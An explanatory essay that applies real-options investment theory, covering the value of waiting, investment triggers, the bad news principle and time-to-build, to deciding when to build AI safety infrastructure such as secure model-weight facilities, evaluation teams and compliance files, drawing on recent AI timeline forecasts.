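# When to build AI safety infrastructure before rules and capabilities are settled

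## What is being decided, and what is uncertain?

AI safety infrastructure is lasting capacity to reduce the risks of AI: secure facilities, systems for testing and monitoring models, trained staff, and the legal authority to act on the findings. It takes money and time to build, and the people who would pay for it do not know which laws will apply to AI in two or three years, or when AI systems will become dangerous enough to make it necessary. They may spend on the wrong thing if they build now, or have nothing ready when they need it if they wait. Economists have studied choices of this kind for decades, mostly for power stations, oil fields and factories, and much of what they learned applies here.

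### Three things to build

Three examples serve throughout, because they differ in the ways that matter for timing.

One example of safety infrastructure is a hardened facility for model weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model, so the facility limits which people and machines can reach them and makes them difficult to copy out. How secure it must be depends on who is trying to get in. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a set of forecasts from a research group called the AI Futures Project, refers to a scale on which security level 3 means protection against "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", from famous hacking groups to disgruntled employees. In August 2026 the forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, since neither company was secure against current AI agents. They said security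 might look better for the weights alone.

Another is a team with tools for testing what models can do. For example, the work listed in the 2025 *Progress Report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes assessments of the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, tools for measuring capabilities as they grow, and methods for checking how well automated monitors watch AI behaviour. Some governments have teams too, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These teams need a continuing supply of new tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that strong models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

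The last example is a file of documents written for one particular law. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to prepare such a file before selling what it calls high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and credit decisions. The file must describe the system, its training data, its test results and its risk controls in the form the law prescribes. The test results have other uses, but money spent on the headings, declarations and legal review is rule-specific, meaning it is useful only if that one rule takes effect. Money spent on the facility or the testing team is largely reusable, because it would be useful under many rules or none.

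### Who decides

A developer that builds a secure facility protects its most valuable property and keeps customers who care about security, but it gives up money and engineers' time that a rival may put into a better model. If thieves take the weights, the damage falls partly on the developer and partly on strangers, such as people whom criminals attack with the stolen model. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore value the facility at less than it is worth to everyone.

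Governments use taxpayers' money and political effort to gain the ability to check companies' claims and enforce rules. A government that moves too early can end up with an agency whose remit fits outdated technology, while one that moves too late has to write laws in a crisis, without staff who know the subject. Funders, such as charities and research agencies, can pay testers who work outside the companies, often faster than a parliament can. But they cannot compel anyone, and each grant uses money that could have gone elsewhere.

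Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still reach opposite conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different limits on how fast they can act. They also describe measures of how far AI is automating a company's own research, a safeguard that every company might want but none might build alone. These measures would give early warning of sudden progress, but a company that shared them could reveal information to competitors and invite regulation.

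### Uncertain rules

Legislators may adopt a proposed rule or drop it. After adopting it, they may rewrite it or delay it, as the European Union did in 2026 with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A court may also strike it down. A delay leaves a finished document file unused, and the file goes out of date as the company updates its product. A rewrite means redoing part of the file. If a court strikes the law down, the file becomes a stranded investment, meaning spending that has lost its use because a rule, a price or a technology changed.

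The same events do little to the facility. Thieves want the weights whatever the legislature does.

News about rules usually comes from scheduled votes, hearings and deadlines, so a company can often name the month in which it will know more. It can also try to influence the result. Capabilities are harder to plan around because there is no schedule for when a model will first be able to do something dangerous. The two uncertainties also affect each other. A frightening demonstration can bring a law forward, and a law that slows development can delay a capability. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the effect of laws that slow it.

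### Uncertain capabilities

Building a safeguard just in time requires knowing its need date, the date from which a law or the danger itself makes it necessary. For dangerous capabilities, the closest available substitute is published forecasts, which shifted substantially both earlier and later in 2025 and 2026.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Its writers later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of the event having happened, were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records how two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their medians later during 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them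 earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier still, by a smaller amount.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
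| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder, a lesser milestone, is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

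The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. In August 2026, Lifland put the middle 80% of his probability for the automated coder between June 2027 and October 2070. A range of more than four decades would have given a government little help in deciding when to have its regulators trained.

The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything (AGI in the table) at 35–65%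 before 2028. Even odds by the end of 2027 would be three years earlier than Kokotajlo's January median and seven years earlier than Lifland's.

The main cause was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. This was in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, an assumption that held for less than a year.

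One report about one company is limited evidence for so large a change, and the group wrote that it had published in a hurry and might have made errors, though it thought them very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Other evidence supports a similar conclusion. The group got mid-2028 by extrapolating from what company staff reported about AI's effect on their own output, and late 2027 from a chart of how many research tasks Anthropic had automated. Mowshowitz (2026) only partly agreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and complained that some people were now treating a possibility as the baseline. His argument about fallbacks is more useful for planning. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

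Outside this one group, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift in prediction markets and in models that project from computing power. They caution that few forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody can properly check the forecasters' calibration, and that rewording a survey question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

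Some forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of them against 18 months of progress and found most too slow, including his own. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. A survey in December 2024 asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Economic forecasts did better. Most people expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Someone deciding on a secure facility should give more weight to the errors in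 capability forecasts, since a stolen model is dangerous whether or not AI has affected the economy.

### The quantities that settle the matter

A forecast alone cannot tell anyone when to build. Five other quantities come in, and the three examples differ on all of them.

The sunk share is the part of the cost that nobody can recover. A developer that abandons a half-built facility can resell some of the hardware but not the design and construction work. Most of the spending on a testing team goes to salaries, which an employer can stop paying, so the sunk part is mainly recruitment and training. The cost of the document file is almost entirely sunk, but it is small.

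Lead time is the time between deciding to build something and the day it works, called the readiness date. For a facility with a two-year lead time, a planner who trusted Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 could have put off the decision until December 2028. A planner who trusted the November forecast, which gave roughly even odds by the end of 2027, should have started at the end of 2025, before the January forecast existed.

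What a delay can achieve depends on how fast information arrives. Waiting six months for a court ruling may settle whether a law survives, whereas waiting from late 2025 to late 2026 for news about AI capabilities brought plenty of information and moved the best-known forecasts later and then much earlier. Official assessments struggle to keep up. The International AI Safety Report, an annual survey of the evidence, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of the year.

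A safeguard that depends less on any one rule is more reusable, so its owner loses less when that rule changes.

The harm from being late varies most of all. A company that finishes its file three months late may pay a fine or lose three months of sales, and the loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Security that comes too late can't undo the theft of model weights, because nobody can recall a copy. A testing team that starts late misses whatever the models could already do when the company released them.

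Accountants combine such quantities using net present value. Money next year is worth less than money today, because today's money can earn a return in the meantime. At a 10% annual return, $110 million next year is worth $100 million now. Dividing by 1.1 to get the present value is called discounting. Net present value is the discounted sum of what a project is expected to bring in, minus what it costs.

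Suppose a facility costs $100 million today and can open within the year. If dangerous capabilities arrive by then, it prevents $165 million in losses. If they don't, it is worth nothing. With a 70% chance of arrival, the expected benefit is $115.5 million next year, or $105 million today at a 10% discount rate, so the net present value is $5 million. With a 60% chance, the benefit is worth only $90 million today, and the facility loses $10 million. The break-even chance is two in three. A change of ten percentage points can therefore reverse the decision, and the forecasts of the best-informed people have moved by years within a few months.

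The calculation compares building today with never building. It omits the owner's option to keep the 100 million for a year, see whether the danger has arrived, and then decide.

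## When does it pay to wait?

When the owner can delay building, waiting can be the better choice even if building at once would make a profit. Suppose a developer already has enough security for its own purposes, and a legislature will vote in a year on a rule that lets only companies with a hardened facility sell AI to banks. The facility would cost the developer $100 million, none of which it can recover. Next year the facility will be worth $260 million if the rule passes, because of the sales it allows, and nothing if the rule fails. The rule has an even chance of passing, the discount rate is 10%, and building is instant.

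A developer that builds today can expect $130 million next year, half of $260 million. That is worth $118.2 million now, $18.2 million more than the cost. By the net present value test, the developer should build today.

A developer that waits spends nothing if the rule fails. If the rule passes, the developer pays $100 million for something worth $260 million, a gain of $160 million. An even chance of that gain is worth $80 million next year, or $72.7 million today. Waiting is therefore worth about $54.5 million more than building now. This difference is the value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by deferring an irreversible choice until more is known. About $45.5 million of it is the money the developer would waste, on average, by building before a vote that might fail. The other $9 million is the interest saved by delaying the cost for a year.

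Economists say a developer that has not yet built holds a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. Building uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building today. That cost totals $172.7 million, for a facility worth $118.2 million.

The developer in this example loses nothing during the year of waiting. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) works through a case where waiting has a cost. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate the factory is worth $1,100, so building today brings a profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386.

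If the price rises, the firm that waited is $27 worse off, because it missed a $100 sale and saved only $73 in interest. But if the price falls, it has avoided a $200 loss. Pindyck then varied the numbers and found that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%. Selling widgets in advance at a fixed price to cancel the risk would not change the decision, so the preference for waiting does not come from a dislike of risk.

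### How much more than its cost must a project be worth?

Uncertainty seldom ends on a single day. The value of a secure facility might drift for years with the value of the models inside it and with the number of customers who care about security. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, gave the standard treatment of this case. Their investor can pay a fixed sunk cost at any time and receive a project. The investor knows what the project is worth today, but its value changes by random percentages from then on. The best policy is to wait until the value reaches a threshold, the investment trigger, which is the expected payoff at which it becomes better to invest now than to wait. In Pindyck's notation:

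V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

- V* is the investment trigger and I is the sunk cost.
- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value, so a larger σ means more uncertainty.
- δ is what the owner of a finished project earns each year, as a share of its value, and a person still waiting does not. For a facility, it is roughly the year's prevented losses and extra sales divided by the facility's total value.
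- β measures how strongly the option's value responds to the project's. When the project becomes 1% more valuable, the option becomes β% more valuable.

In the standard case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. The terms containing r − δ disappear, and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04, or 2. So β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2), which is 1/2 + 3/2 = 2, and the trigger is 2 × I. An investor considering a facility that costs $100 million should wait until it is worth $200 million.

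The easiest way to see why the threshold is 200, and not 150 or 300, is to try other thresholds. An earlier working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), used this method. Suppose the facility costs $100 million and is worth the same amount today. The developer decides in advance to build when its value first reaches $C million. A dollar received on that unknown date is worth (100/C)^β today. This amount falls as C rises, because a higher value takes longer to reach and may never be reached.

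| Build when the facility is worth ($m) | Profit on that day ($m) | Value today of a dollar on that day | Value today of the plan ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | $0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | $0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | $0.11 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 300 | $0.06 | 18.8 |

Building today would earn nothing, but the right to build later is worth $25 million. Plans with triggers just above or below 200 are only slightly worse, so a developer that somewhat misjudges the trigger loses little.

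The trigger itself moves a good deal with the inputs. With r at 4% throughout:

| σ | δ | β | Trigger, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 20% | 9.22 | 1.12 |

More uncertainty raises the trigger, while a larger yearly benefit from the finished project, δ, lowers it. If δ were zero, the investor would never build, however valuable the project, because waiting would lose nothing. If δ were enormous, the investor would have to build now or never, and the ordinary net present value test would be correct. Much of the disagreement about when to build a safeguard is therefore about δ, or how much the safeguard would do in its first years.

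Uncertainty also makes the option more valuable and its owner slower to use it. In the mid-1980s, the price of oil fell and became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling rights but spent less on drilling, and Pindyck thought uncertainty might explain why.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nothing is uncertain. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives one rule for decisions in economics, biology and machine learning, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate. Suppose a facility costs $100 million to build, its value is certain to grow by 5% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. When the facility is worth $150 million, the profit from building is $50 million. Another year adds $7.5 million, or 15%, so the owner should wait. At $200 million, the profit is $100 million and another year adds $10 million, or 10%. That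 equals the discount rate, so the owner should build then.

Such multiples are harder to trust for AI. An oil company can estimate σ from decades of prices, but no traded asset tracks the value of a secure facility or a testing team. Pindyck notes that without such an asset there is no theory of the correct discount rate, so someone has to choose it. The model gives good reason to set the trigger above the cost when its assumptions hold, but little reason to require that an AI safeguard be worth twice its cost before anyone builds it.

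### Only the bad news counts

In the facility example, the value of waiting doesn't depend on the $260 million the facility is worth if the rule passes. If the facility were worth $2,600 million instead, building today would be worth $1,081.8 million and waiting $1,136.4 million, so the gap would still be $54.5 million. The developer ends up with the facility under either plan if the rule passes, so the facility's value cancels out of the comparison. The plans differ only in when the developer pays and in what happens if the rule fails.

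The bad news principle, from Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), is that, for a given return today, willingness to invest now depends on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the good news is. "Bad" here means bad for the investor. For the owner of a safeguard, the bad news is that the law has failed or that the danger is further off than people feared, though everyone else may welcome it.

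A working paper of the same title, Bernanke (1980), states the principle as a rule that one should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Suppose the facility would also prevent some losses during the coming year, however the vote goes. If the developer builds today, it has a one-in-two chance of wasting $100 million, an expected loss of $45.5 million in today's money. If it waits, it bears the losses the facility would have prevented that year, but saves $9 million in interest. It should therefore build today only if the facility would prevent more than about $54.5 million of losses before the vote.

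Bernanke concluded that an investor may be right to make an investment with a small positive net present value while deferring one with an enormous net present value. Profit determines whether a project is worth doing at some point, but the right time to do it depends on what could go wrong in the next period.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extended the result to projects whose profits rise and fall indefinitely. As a consequence, a price ceiling or tax that affects only profits above the level at which a firm would invest makes the project less valuable but doesn't change that level.

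A tenfold increase in the estimated damage from stolen model weights strengthens the case for eventually owning a secure facility. It is not in itself a reason to start building this year if the damage cannot happen during the wait and the developer can have the facility ready as soon as the danger appears. The second condition does not hold for anything that takes years to build.

### A vote differs from a price

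Oil prices move a little every day, whereas a law stays the same for years, and then a legislature either changes it all at once or leaves it alone. The uncertainty is the probability of an event, often one with a date. In this respect, the two-period example is closer to regulation than the model with the drifting value.

Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, argued that the difference can reverse the usual conclusion. Tax rates tend to stay constant for many years and then jump. In their model, uncertainty about prices raised the return that firms required and slowed investment, while uncertainty about taxes had the opposite effect. The published version, Hassett and Metcalf (1999), makes the slightly weaker claim that the time until a firm invests can fall as tax policy becomes more uncertain, because the expected chance of a switch reduces the gain from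 delay.

Although uncertainty about the rule favored waiting, uncertainty about a subsidy can favor building sooner. Suppose the facility would prevent $40 million of losses in the coming year and the government pays $20 million of the cost, leaving the developer to pay $80 million. Building today is worth 118.2 + 40 − 80, or $78.2 million. If the subsidy is certain to continue, waiting for the vote is worth $81.8 million, so the developer waits. If there is an even chance that the government will scrap the subsidy during the year, the expected cost of building later rises from $80 million to $90 million. Waiting is then worth only $77.3 million, so the developer builds at once.

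So a government might encourage early investment in safeguards by offering help that could end soon, but if it often withdraws help, companies may stop believing its other promises. Pindyck, writing about policy in general, instead thought that stability and credibility might stimulate investment more than tax incentives do.

Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, studied the case where a change is coming but its content is unknown. A firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new shops, which no other firm can use. It decides once how much to invest in each, and it can store both projects and cash. The government has announced a tax reform but not the new rate. Stokey proved that if the firm knows the date but is at all uncertain about the rate, its best policy is always to invest nothing for a period just before the reform. This period is short if the possible rates are close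 together, and if the reform is far away, the firm invests as usual until nearer the date. When the rate becomes known, the firm invests in its stored projects in a burst, which is larger if the tax is lower.

In Stokey's numerical example, the tax rate is 25%, and in six months it will change to either 15%, with a probability of 55%, or 35%. The firm is still growing, but it stops investing for the whole six months while its existing equipment wears out. It starts to save cash after about six weeks. On the day of the reform, its capital jumps. If the rate has fallen, the firm wants to spend more than it has saved and must leave some projects for slightly later. Compared with a firm that cannot keep projects for later, it gets about 91% of the benefit of knowing the new rate from the start, although that benefit is small in this example.

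A company planning several testing sites has reason to wait if a vote in six months will settle which tests regulators accept. The sites will still be available after the vote, and the company can then fit them to the rule that passed. By waiting, it gives up six months of testing.

The result weakens when nobody knows the date of the reform, a case Stokey also modeled by letting the reform arrive at random. The firm still stores projects and cash if the reform is likely to come soon, but if the chance in any given month is small enough, it stores nothing and invests almost as though no reform were coming. Bernanke had likewise argued in 1980 that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

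If the facility would prevent $20 million of losses in each year before the vote, each year of delay in the vote adds $20 million to the losses from waiting to build.

| Years until the vote | Value of building today ($m) | Value of waiting for the vote ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 | 72.7 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| 4 | 58.5 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 64.1 | 49.7 |

The developer should wait if the decision on the rule is up to three years away and build if it is four or more years away, even though the odds of the rule passing are the same. Waiting for regulatory clarity is therefore a good reason to delay when a vote is due in the spring, but a weak one when no legislature has set a date.

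### What the case for waiting assumes

*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) traces the value of waiting to three conditions: an uncertain future, some sunk cost, and a chance to delay. It points out that most formal models assume the whole cost is sunk and waiting is free, so they cannot show how much each contributes. For AI safeguards, it helps to separate four assumptions: the cost is sunk, delay has no penalty, information arrives whether or not one invests, and no rival can take the opportunity away.

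Waiting is worth less when the developer can resell or reuse more of what it builds. If it could sell its facility for $60 million after a failed vote, the value of waiting would fall from $54.5 million to $27.3 million. The result is the same if it keeps the building and finds another use for it worth $60 million. If it could recover the full $100 million, only the $9 million of interest would remain. Dixit and Pindyck treat the ability to pull out as a separate option that makes a firm more willing to invest. An employer has much of that ability with a testing team but almost none with documents prepared for one law.

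A penalty for delay reduces the value of waiting. Suppose there is a 40% chance that thieves will steal the developer's model weights before the vote, at a cost of $150 million. The expected loss from waiting is then $60 million, more than the $54.5 million that waiting is worth, so the developer should build. The $60 million excludes losses to others, and expected loss may be the wrong measure for irreversible harm.

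Delay can also make the safeguard itself more expensive. Dixit and Pindyck considered a case where the cost of adding capacity rises each year, for instance because other firms have taken the best sites. By their formula, a cost that rises 5% a year lowers the trigger, the value at which investing becomes worthwhile, from twice the cost in the standard case to about 1.4 times. Security engineers could similarly become more expensive if every AI company started hiring them after the same incident.

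The third assumption holds well for a vote, which takes place whether or not a particular company has built anything. It holds less well for dangerous capabilities, though a company can learn something about them without building, from published forecasts and other people's tests. To show how much additional information is worth, Bernanke's working paper represents an investor's belief as an urn of marbles, white for favourable evidence and black for unfavourable. Each new observation adds a marble. With two white marbles out of four, one more white marble raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. With fifty out of a hundred, it raises the estimate to only 50.5%. The less an investor knows, the more the next observation changes the estimate and the stronger the reason to wait.

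Median forecasts of when AI will reach given capabilities have moved by years within a few months, which suggests that a government could learn a lot by waiting. But often only those who have already invested get the information that would settle its decision. A government without testers cannot find out for itself what the models can do, and it learns little about which tests work by watching others. If it waits a year, it may know hardly more than it does now, and its only gain would be deferring the cost.

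Stokey's firm can wait only because nobody else can use its projects. She writes that if several investors could take up a project, they would compete to be first and nobody would delay. McDonald and Siegel considered a milder threat, that the opportunity may suddenly become worthless, and showed that this risk works like a higher discount rate. In the standard case, a 10% chance each year of losing the opportunity lowers the project value at which a firm should invest from twice the cost to about one and a half times.

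Competition does not always hurry investors. Maoz, building on earlier work, explains that when other firms can enter a market freely, their entry caps only the highest profits. The prospect of those profits does not affect when a firm should invest, so each firm's trigger for investing stays the same. The question for a developer is therefore whether a rival could take the opportunity, such as a contract for which only one company will qualify, or would only make it less profitable later.

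All of these models also leave out construction time. Pindyck's factory is finished on the day the firm decides to build it, and the developer in the facility example can wait for the vote, then build and start selling to banks the same day.

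## How do long lead times change the answer?

Suppose the $100 million facility takes a year to build and nothing else in the example changes, so the vote is still a year away and the odds are still even. If the developer starts today, the facility opens on the day the rule takes effect. If the developer waits for the vote, the facility opens a year late, and the developer cannot sell to banks in the meantime. Call the loss from that year x, valued on the day of the vote.

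Starting today is worth p × V / (1 + r) − I, and waiting is worth p × (V − I − x) / (1 + r). Here p is the chance that the rule passes, V is the value of the finished facility, I is its cost and r is the discount rate. V cancels out of the comparison, and starting today is better when

p × x > I × (1 + r − p)

The left side is the expected loss from being late. The right side is what the developer saves by waiting, which is a year's interest on the cost, I × r, plus the expected waste from the rule failing, I × (1 − p). In the example, the right side is $10 million plus $50 million, or $60 million, so x has to be more than $120 million.

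This condition is hard to meet. If the $260 million came from ten equal years of sales, missing one year would cost only about $40 million, and the developer should still wait. The loss could exceed $120 million if banks signed long contracts with the first companies to qualify, or if thieves stole the weights during the gap.

The better the odds of the rule, the smaller the loss that justifies an early start:

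| Chance that the rule passes | Loss from lateness that justifies starting today ($m) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 267 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 70% | 57 |
| 90% | 22 |

If the developer could sell the facility for $60 million after a failed vote, the break-even loss at even odds would fall from $120 million to $60 million.

Bernanke's bad news principle needs a correction here because it looks only at what happens if the rule fails. With a lead time, a developer that waited also loses if the rule passes, because it is not ready. A longer lead time does not remove the reason to hurry. If the facility takes three years to build, a developer that starts today will open two years after the vote, and one that waits for the vote will open three years after it. The same condition applies, with x as the loss from not being ready in that third year.

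### How uncertainty can speed up building

In the standard models, more uncertainty means a longer wait. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed in *Investment Lags* that it can instead mean a shorter one. Marmer and Slade (2018) explain why in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*. In their model, a firm commits its money at the start, waits for the project to be finished, and can then abandon it if the market has turned, which limits the loss from bad news. Good news is worth little to a firm that has not yet started, because the good market may have passed by the time it finishes.

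In an invented example, a facility costs $100 million and serves a market that opens in a year and lasts two years. Its expected profit after running costs is $45 million a year, but the developer learns the actual figure only when the market opens, and can close the facility if the profit is negative. The interest rate is zero.

| Possible yearly profits, equally likely ($m) | Start today ($m) | Wait for news, then build in a year ($m) | Wait for news, then build instantly ($m) |
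|---|---|---|---|
| 45 for certain | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 or 5 | −10 | 0 | 35 |
| 120 or −30 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 160 or −70 | 60 | 30 | 110 |

The average profit is the same in every row. If construction takes a year, the developer should not start the project in the first two rows but should start today in the last two, where profits are most uncertain. If construction is instant, it should wait in every row where news is expected. The result depends on the option to close, because without it starting today would lose $10 million in every row.

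Safeguards differ in how easily their owners can shut them down. A company can turn a hardened facility into an ordinary data center or dismiss a testing team. A legal duty to keep the facility or team running would remove that option and the incentive that comes with it.

Marmer and Slade tested the idea with data from 1835 to 1986 on 441 American copper mines, most of which have known opening dates. A mine's processing plant fixes its scale years before it produces copper, but the owner can still postpone the opening. When copper prices fell in early 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced delays to several projects due to open that year. Marmer and Slade found that greater price uncertainty encouraged companies to open mines and, for many mines, lowered the copper price at which they did so.

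There are reasons to doubt Marmer and Slade's finding. Their data covered 150 years, so they had to use rough substitutes for some of the key quantities. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, points out that when they estimated Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, they got a relationship between uncertainty and investment that changed direction. Studies of oil drilling and refinery expansion mostly found that uncertainty delays investment. Marmer and Slade replied that drilling a well or enlarging a plant is a smaller decision than opening a mine. By that reasoning, a developer adding guards and access controls to an existing building should behave like the driller, and one planning a new secure site like the mine owner.

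Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, changed Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it had an exact solution, which shows when the reversal happens. Uncertainty always discourages investment if the lag is short enough, but with a long enough lag, more uncertainty encourages investment over some range, which widens as the lag grows. An earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds the effect in the investment trigger, which first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. The table above has a similar threshold, since the extra uncertainty doesn't make an early start more attractive until the bad outcome is bad enough to make closing worthwhile.

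### Projects that can stop halfway

Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, reached the opposite conclusion. They model a firm that builds a factory for $6 million and can spend at most $1 million a year, so the work takes at least six years. The firm can stop at any point and resume later at no cost. The value of a finished factory changes unpredictably, by about 20% a year, and the factory would earn 6% of its value each year.

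A long building time raises the value a finished factory must reach before the firm should start building. The spending has a present value of $5.65 million. The firm should wait until a finished factory would be worth $11.02 million today, but if it could build instantly, $8.6 million would be enough.

Most of that rise comes from lost income, because the firm misses the factory's earnings during six years of construction. Subtracting those earnings reduces the $11.02 million to $7.69 million, which is 1.36 times the present value of the spending. The premium for uncertainty is therefore nearly the same as for the instant factory, which has to be worth 1.43 times its cost.

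The trigger falls as the work proceeds, so a value too low to justify starting can still justify finishing. With $3 million left to spend, the firm should continue as long as a finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million. With $1 million left, $1.82 million is enough.

In Majd and Pindyck's model, a firm can pause during the work without loss, while in Bar-Ilan and Strange's it commits everything at the start but can abandon the finished project. A developer that paused work on a safeguard would probably lose something. Majd and Pindyck noted that a real firm would pay to maintain a half-built factory and keep the workers it needs to resume. Trained security engineers find other jobs, and a disbanded research group loses much of its knowledge, a risk DuPont took when it halted research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about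 public research programs and training, which are costly to start and stop as forecasts change.

Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that a longer lag no longer raises the trigger if the owner can reverse the project easily enough or its value grows fast enough. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, provides a formula for the fast-growth case. For a project that costs 100, with a payoff that grows 10% a year and a discount rate of 20%, the trigger is 235 if the payoff comes at once. With a two-year delay it is 192, because the payoff will have grown by the time it arrives.

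Delaney then considers an investor who does not know the odds and plans for the worst plausible ones. With enough doubt and a long enough delay, the conclusion reverses. For one strong level of doubt, an eight-year delay raises the trigger to about 258, above the original 235. This investor's worst case is slow growth in the payoff. For a government deciding on a safeguard, the worst case would be the danger arriving early, so the same caution would push it to start sooner.

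One of Jeon's results that bears on safeguards is that a firm may be right to start building a plant before a ban on selling its product ends. If the ban will last two years and the plant takes three to build, the firm loses no sales to the ban, since it would have spent those years building anyway. A company that expects regulators to open a market on a known date can therefore count back from that date to decide when to start building.

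Jeon also proves that uncertainty about the building time speeds up investment. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar that arrives in exactly three years is worth 75.1 cents today, while a dollar that arrives in either one year or five, with equal odds, is worth 76.5 cents. In *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build*, Jeon and Nishihara calculate the fixed building time that would be worth the same to the firm as an uncertain one. This reasoning applies to income, which loses value gradually the longer it is delayed. For a safeguard, uncertainty about the building time is a disadvantage because an overrun means more time unprotected, which is also a reason to start earlier.

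### A date for readiness

Planners of a safeguard against dangerous capabilities have no vote date to count back from when setting a schedule. They risk finishing too early or too late, a problem power companies have long faced.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modeled an electricity company that has to meet whatever demand appears. Each kilowatt of idle capacity costs it $100 a year, and each kilowatt of shortage costs $250. When a plant took one year to build, the company built its next plant about a year later under highly uncertain demand than under almost predictable demand. When a plant took eight years, which is typical of the industry, it built slightly earlier under highly uncertain demand.

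They explain that a company able to build instantly worries only about idle plants, since it can fix any shortage at once. A company with a long lag must also worry about shortages, and the two concerns roughly offset each other. In the simplest version of the model, with steady growth in demand and no discounting, the cheapest plan leaves the company short of capacity 100/(100 + 250), or 29%, of the time.

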